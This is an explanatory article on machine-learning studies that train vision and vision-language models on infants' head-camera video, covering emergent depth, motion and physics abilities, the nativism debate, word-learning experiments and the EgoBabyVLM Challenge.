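A good score could come from what the model learned or from the readout, the method used to get answers from it. To separate the two, Aw and colleagues tested every combination of two training methods and two readouts on a smaller version of the model with 170 million parameters. In the alternative training method, they hid 90% of both frames. The alternative readout, feature matching, finds the patches whose internal descriptions are most similar. They also trained DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on BabyView and applied feature matching to it.

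| Training on BabyView | Readout | Motion | Depth | Boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First frame visible | Change and compare | 61.6% | 94.2% | 0.496 |
| First frame visible | Feature matching | 52.6% | 87.2% | 0.417 |
| Both frames 90% hidden | Change and compare | 54.2% | 71.8% | 0.479 |
| Both frames 90% hidden | Feature matching | 34.4% | 69.5% | 0.379 |
| DINOv3 | Feature matching | 34.9% | 72.8% | 0.484 |

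Both parts help on every task. The advantage over DINOv3 is large for motion and depth but nearly disappears for boundaries, where DINOv3 scored 0.484 with the simpler readout and 0.519 when the researchers gave it pictures with four times as many pixels. The claim that models learn much more from children's video with this kind of training is therefore well supported for motion and depth, but rather weak for finding objects.

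### The order in which abilities appeared

The researchers tested the smaller model at intervals during training and recorded when each ability reached 80% of its eventual improvement. Depth reached that point after 4.6% of training, physical prediction after 8.7%, motion after 17.4% and object boundaries after 69.8%. Aw and colleagues warn that this order partly reflects how hard each test is and how it is scored, which complicates any comparison with the order in which infants develop.

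Their own numbers support the warning. Motion reached 50% of its eventual improvement before physical prediction did. The depth readout is built from the motion readout, so depth can hardly come first in any fundamental sense. It probably appears early because choosing the farther of two points requires less precision than locating a point to within a few pixels. The training video also begins when the children are about five months old, an age when infants can already use the difference between their two eyes' views to judge depth.

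### Expectations about physical events

Aw and colleagues also made a test of simple physics from 100 pairs of pictures in which a hand moves something on a table. The model gets the first picture and the hand's new position, and must predict the rest of the second picture. For example, if the hand pushes one block into another, the second block should move too. The larger BabyView-trained model was right on 95% or 99% of trials, depending on how the researchers measured similarity.

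This standard is easy to meet because a prediction counts as right if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting picture. On a finer scale, where 0 means no predicted change and 1 means a perfect match, the model scored 0.93 for objects moving as a whole but 0.74 to 0.79 when one object was resting on another.

V-JEPA2, a video model from Meta that predicts internal features instead of pixels, did much worse with the same footage. It scored 96% after its usual training on a large video collection and 37% after training on BabyView. After the BabyView training, it still reached 53.5% on ImageNet with a linear readout, about the same as DINOv2, so the training had worked. The comparison is inexact because the researchers had to score V-JEPA2's features instead of pictures, but a difference this large suggests that the method matters as well as the data.

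Two frames less than half a second apart can't show whether a model has object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when hidden. Aw and colleagues left object permanence out of their tests because it also requires memory. Other researchers have tested physical expectations over longer stretches of video with violation of expectation, a method from infant research based on infants' tendency to look longer at events that seem impossible. For models, researchers measure prediction error instead of looking time. They compare videos of a possible and an impossible event, and count the pair as correct if the error is larger for the impossible one, so guessing would score 50%.

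In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, Legris and colleagues (2025) had limited success with an earlier V-JEPA model trained on SAYCam. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) reported similar results for a V-JEPA model trained on BabyView. Their model's accuracy stayed near 50% on a set of videos called Physical Concepts. On another set, IntPhys 1, it rose from about 50% before training to the mid-50s when they counted only errors around the time of the impossible event.

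Xu and Cai also showed that the usual scoring can mislead. Researchers normally average the error over the whole picture, so a model can pass because of errors far from the impossible event. On videos testing whether objects move along continuous paths, the SAYCam model scored about 80% by the usual method but 54% when Xu and Cai counted only the error where the impossible event happened.

A V-JEPA model trained on two million Internet videos did better on some principles, but it was also about seven times larger and had trained on a hundred times as many clips. Its better results are therefore poor evidence that children's video lacks the information needed to learn them. All four models that Xu and Cai compared scored below 50% on whether a moving object keeps its direction.

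### How much is built in?

Psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke have argued that infants understand objects so early that some of this knowledge must be innate. In *Learning visual cognition from children's visual experiences* (Aw, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the Stanford group presented a forerunner of their 2026 model as evidence that visual abilities can emerge with "minimal innate priors". They avoided readouts trained on labels, but two of its components had been trained on other data, which weakened the argument. The 2026 model has no such components.

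People designed the model's readouts. They chose to find objects by nudging a patch, and they decided how far to nudge it and that the corners should stay still. Aw and colleagues acknowledge this and liken the readouts to circuits that evolution might have wired into the brain. In their position, which they call "architectural nativism", the learning method and a few short procedures are innate, while knowledge of how things look and move comes from experience. They add that every readout, including feature matching, contains instructions of some kind.

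This seems a fair description of the model, and it counts against the view that infants need extensive innate knowledge of objects. The readouts are short, and they work much worse for depth when the training is different, so much of the ability must come from the video. But a nativist could reply that "whatever moves together is one object" is close to the concept Spelke attributes to infants, written as a procedure. The experiment shows that the procedure is useful but gives no evidence that infants have it. Aw and colleagues suggest that children might instead learn such procedures during development, but the team has not yet tried to reproduce that learning in a model.

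The model's performance also doesn't contradict the ImageNet result, because the tasks are different. The model can find the edges of a mug without having a category for mugs. Aw and colleagues leave named categories to future work that would combine the model with the speech children hear.

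## Connecting words to what the child sees

To learn the word "ball", a child has to connect it with the right thing in view, and ordinary talk doesn't make that easy. For example, a father may ask "Where's your ball?" because it has rolled under the sofa. His daughter hears the word while she sees the sofa, a rug and her father, but not the ball.

One common answer in psychology is cross-situational learning. A child may mistake what "ball" refers to in a single moment, but over hundreds of moments the word should coincide with balls more often than with sofas.

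### A model that learned from one child

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University tried this on SAYCam. They trained a vision-language model, which learns from pictures together with text, on 61 hours of video from one Australian boy, Sam. That is about 1% of his waking hours over the period of the recordings, according to Science News' *How do babies learn words?*

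One part of the model turns a video frame into a vector (a list of numbers), and another does the same for an utterance by averaging vectors for its words. The vision part had already trained on Sam's video alone. Further training then moves each frame's vector closer to that of the utterance spoken at the time, and away from those of other utterances. For a batch of frames *v* and utterances *u*, it minimizes the average of

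−log [ exp(*v*ᵢ · *u*ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*v*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ / τ) ]

along with the same expression with frames and utterances swapped. The fraction is large when a frame matches its own utterance better than it matches the others in the batch, and the constant τ sets how heavily the closest competitors count. Researchers call this contrastive training.

The team tested the model on 22 common categories, such as "crib" and "car", by giving it a word and four frames, one of which matched the word. It chose the correct frame 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned images from across the web, reached only 66.7% on the same questions, so some of them must be ambiguous. Lake, quoted in Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words*, concluded that "relatively generic learning mechanisms" can do this part of word learning.

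Vong told Science Friday that the model never learned "hand", because hands are in view whatever anybody is talking about. Contrastive training works only if a word distinguishes some frames from others, and "hand" hardly does. The model also had only modest success on 64 other categories, tested with material from outside Sam's video.

One boy's recordings might have been unusually good for learning. In *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, Vong and Lake used speech-recognition software to transcribe the videos of all three SAYCam children, which gave them about seven times as much text. A model trained on the videos from the first study with automatic transcripts scored 56.9%. A model trained only on Sam's other videos scored 57.1% on the same test, so it had not simply memorized the scenes that the test frames came from. Training on all of Sam's videos raised the score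 to 63.2%.

They then trained a separate model on each child and tested it on frames from that child's own videos, with 41 categories. The best models for the three children scored 51%, 49% and 43%. Accuracy differed between children but changed little when the simple language part was replaced with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. After watching some of the videos, Vong and Lake suspected that the third child's model did worse because the parents often talked to each other about things not in view.

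### Measuring how well words match the view

Semantic alignment is how far the words spoken at a moment correspond to what is in view at that moment. Lin and colleagues measured it for whole datasets:

1. Pair each utterance with a frame from the same moment and use CLIP to score how well they match. The score is the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is higher when the vectors point in similar directions. Call the distribution of these scores *P*.
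2. Shuffle the utterances so that each frame gets a random one, and score the pairs again. Call this distribution *Q*.
3. Calculate how different *P* and *Q* are with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

*A* = JSD(*P* ‖ *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), where *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. With base-2 logarithms, *A* ranges from 0, when true and random pairs have the same distribution of scores, to 1, when their scores never overlap.

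| Dataset | *A*, scored with CLIP | *A*, scored with Perception Encoder | Average words per utterance or caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.012 | 0.059 | 5 |
| Ego4D (adults' head cameras) | 0.017 | 0.043 | 4 |
| HowTo (instructional videos) | 0.193 | 0.418 | 13 |
| COCO-MC (captioned photographs) | 0.916 | 0.969 | 10 |

Perception Encoder is a newer model of the same kind that also handles video. The scores differ a lot between the two models, and the order of BabyView and Ego4D reverses, but home video scores far below instructional video and captioned photographs with both.

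BabyView's low alignment values are compatible with a fair number of useful moments, since an alignment of 0.012 does not mean that only 1.2% of utterances match the picture. Suppose one utterance in eight matches and the rest are no better than random pairs. Even if the matching pairs were perfectly distinguishable, the formula would give only about 0.07. If one in four matched, it would give at most 0.14.

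In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimated that number more directly. They used 325 hours of speech from 19 children aged 5 to 36 months, all in English-speaking BabyView families. For each utterance, they used CLIP to score how well it matched one video frame per second, and kept the highest score. They counted the utterance as highly aligned if that score was at least 0.24, a threshold from earlier work.

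On average, 12.64% of utterances passed. Typical ones were "Don't bite your toys" and "There's your green chair". Adults' conversations with each other often scored low, as did talk about absent things, such as the cows the child would see in Ohio. Some families were close to 16% and others closer to 8%, so one child may get twice as many clear examples per utterance as another. The researchers found only a slight decline in alignment, in longer utterances, although they had expected it to fall as children grew and talk became more abstract.

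### Can a model trained on captions judge this?

Both measures depend on models trained on web captions, which people write to describe a picture. Speech like "Hi baby" doesn't resemble a caption, so a low score might reflect the style of the speech more than its content.

Tan and colleagues checked their CLIP scores against human judgments. They took 732 pairs of frames and utterances and asked 80 adults to match a frame to one of four utterances, or an utterance to one of four frames. People did better on pairs with higher scores. At 0.25, the cutoff for "highly aligned", they were right only about half the time, so the standard is modest.

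The scores are sometimes too high or too low. "Should I get you a fork?" scored fairly high in a kitchen with no fork in view, but people could match some pairs that CLIP scored low. CLIP crops each picture to a square from the middle, which discards more than 40% of BabyView's tall frame, including the bottom, where a picture book may be. If a mother names a toy two seconds before her son turns to it, the method also misses the match. Tan and colleagues suspect that a wider time window would recover some aligned moments.

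Lin and colleagues checked their measure by giving the wrong captions to more and more of the photographs, and *A* fell steadily. This shows that *A* detects wrong captions, but the human test is better evidence about speech to toddlers. Lin and colleagues also tried three other ways of scoring, one of which compares the utterance with a software-generated caption for the same frame.

Part of the difference between datasets may come from utterance length. Tan and colleagues found higher scores for longer utterances, and utterances in the instructional videos average 13 words, compared with five in BabyView. But length could hardly explain a sixteenfold difference, and it seems safe to conclude that children rarely hear a description of what they are looking at.

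### The EgoBabyVLM Challenge

Lin and colleagues, a group from Meta, Stanford, the École Normale Supérieure and the University of Tokyo that includes Frank, turned this problem into a public competition in May 2026. Entrants train a vision-language model using only BabyView release 2025.1, so they may not start from a vision or language model pretrained on other data.

The main test, Machine-DevBench, has about 3,700 trials in ten tasks. Two tasks cover nouns and adjectives, and eight cover sentences that involve, for example, negation, counting, prepositions or comparisons. Guessing would score 50%. The words come from the model's training transcripts and range from rare to common, so a model can't fail just because it was never trained on a word.

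The researchers generated the test automatically, using Google's Gemma 4 to write the captions, an image generator to produce photorealistic and cartoon pictures, and Gemma 4 and Perception Encoder to filter out poor trials. The test might therefore favor models that resemble the ones used to build it. As a check, the researchers compared it with DevBench, an earlier test that people assembled by hand, and scores on the two correlated strongly across the models they had trained.

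Entrants also lose credit if training on both frames and transcripts makes the model worse at vision or language. The organizers compare the model's vision with that of a DINOv2 model trained on the same frames, and its language with that of a text-only model trained on the same transcripts.

The researchers provided two baselines. CLIP+ alternates contrastive training with separate training on pictures and on text. LLaVA learns by generating the words that go with a picture. They also trained both models on the other datasets, cut to roughly similar sizes, and on photographs with shuffled captions.

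| Training data | CLIP+, words | CLIP+, grammar | CLIP+, overall | LLaVA, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 53.4% | 53.8% | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Ego4D | 50.2% | 51.5% | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| HowTo | 60.6% | 51.6% | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| COCO-MC | 68.8% | 64.1% | 66.5% | 61.9% |
| COCO-MC, 75% of captions shuffled | 64.3% | 58.1% | 61.2% | 50.9% |
| COCO-MC, all captions shuffled | 49.2% | 48.2% | 48.8% | 49.4% |

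The BabyView models score close to chance. Large models trained on web data can pass the test, with one version of CLIP scoring 78.8% and a full-sized LLaVA scoring 93.4%. Meta's *Leaderboard* compares the BabyView baselines with such web-trained models and treats the COCO-MC scores as an upper bound for the same training recipe.

Learning from both sources also made the models worse at some tasks. After CLIP+ training on BabyView, the vision part's ImageNet accuracy fell from 52.9% to 47.5%, although its depth estimates improved slightly. On the language tests, CLIP+ training lowered the text model's score by about one point, and LLaVA training lowered its text model's score by about four. These lower language scores are evidence against the idea that visual input helps a small model learn language, at least with these two methods.

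Lin and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to alignment. The shuffled captions are good evidence that alignment matters, because shuffling changed only which words were paired with which photographs. But alignment can't be the whole explanation. With three-quarters of its captions shuffled, COCO-MC can have an alignment of at most about 0.14, which is below the 0.193 of instructional video. CLIP+ still scored 61.2% on it, against 56.1% for instructional video.

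Something else about the photographs must help CLIP+. They are probably more varied than home video, and they look more like the generated pictures in the test. Each correct caption also describes the whole picture, while a parent's well-aligned remark may mention only one thing in a cluttered room.

### Why the SAYCam model did better

The BabyView result appears to contradict the one from Sam's video, and the different number of choices in the two tests doesn't explain the gap. CLIP+ trained on BabyView scored 52.0% on nouns with two choices, while the model trained on Sam's video scored 61.6% with four. If Sam's model had learned some of the words and guessed at random on the rest, it had learned about 49% of them and would score about 74% with two choices. The same calculation gives 62% to 67% for the three models in the follow-up.

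The test pictures probably explain much of the difference. Sam's model had to recognize a crib in frames from Sam's home, where it may well have been the same crib every time. The BabyView models had to recognize computer-generated cribs, some of them cartoons. Sam's model also did much worse on pictures from outside his video, so the two results may be more similar than they seem.

Sam's test used only categories that were common in both the video and the speech, while Machine-DevBench includes rare words. The training data differed too. Vong and colleagues selected speech directed to the child, and the 61 hours came from a single home. BabyView combines 31 children's homes, so "ball" occurs with many different balls in different rooms. That should eventually help a model recognize new balls, but it may make the word harder to learn at first, when each home provides only a few clear examples.

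Testing the BabyView models on frames from BabyView homes, with common words and four choices, could distinguish between these explanations. If the models scored around 50%, the problem would be generalizing to new pictures. If they stayed near 25%, which is chance, the problem would be learning the words in the first place.

### Is the learning algorithm the bottleneck?

The competition's organizers think the main obstacle is how models learn. On its homepage, *EgoBabyVLM Challenge*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) predict that beating the baselines will probably take new objectives, architectures or curricula, "not new data". Children learn from weakly aligned experience, while the same models learn much from a similar amount of captioned photographs. On this view, children must have some way of using weak alignment that the models lack.

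This is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. The 863 hours amount to less than three months of one child's waking life, and a two-year-old has had roughly nine times as much. The captioned photographs show only that this quantity is enough when the alignment is high. A learner that gets a clear example only once in eight utterances may need more utterances. For Sam, training with the same method on all the videos, instead of only those in the first study, raised the score by about six points.

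The models also received less information than the child did from the same hours. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they trained the models on single frames and written transcripts, which leave out movement, tone of voice and the order of events. Both baselines were small, so it is unclear whether larger models would fail in the same way.

Many pairs of one frame and one utterance also don't contain enough information for any algorithm to connect the two. On the pairs that CLIP scored lowest, the adults in Tan and colleagues' test did about as well as guessing, even though they already knew English and could recognize the objects. A learner can make use of "Where's your ball?" if it remembers the ball rolling away, or sees the father reach under the sofa and pull it out.

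Several remedies Lin and colleagues propose would use this kind of information. They suggest models that track what people refer to over longer stretches, follow gaze and pointing, and connect words to actions and their effects. They also suggest models that learn which part of a picture goes with which part of a sentence, and training that tolerates mismatches. An entry that succeeded by using whole videos would have a better algorithm, but it would also have more input than the baselines, even though both used the same recordings.

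Researchers emphasized different things when they spoke to WIRED about the challenge in 2026. Frank pointed to the richness of children's experience, including touch, and said learners clearly need more than language. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, doubted that "pure pattern learning systems" could learn everything a child does from the same data, and noted how much structure is built into the brain. Lake, now at Princeton, said the mystery is how children become so capable by age two.

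If Frank is right about touch, BabyView lacks some of the information children use, and no algorithm can recover it from the video. On Tenenbaum's view, a model with more built-in structure could do much better on the same recordings. Aw and colleagues' results on motion and depth give some support for this in vision. But their model doesn't learn words, and it compares frames that are too close together in time to connect a father's question with a ball that rolled away a minute earlier.
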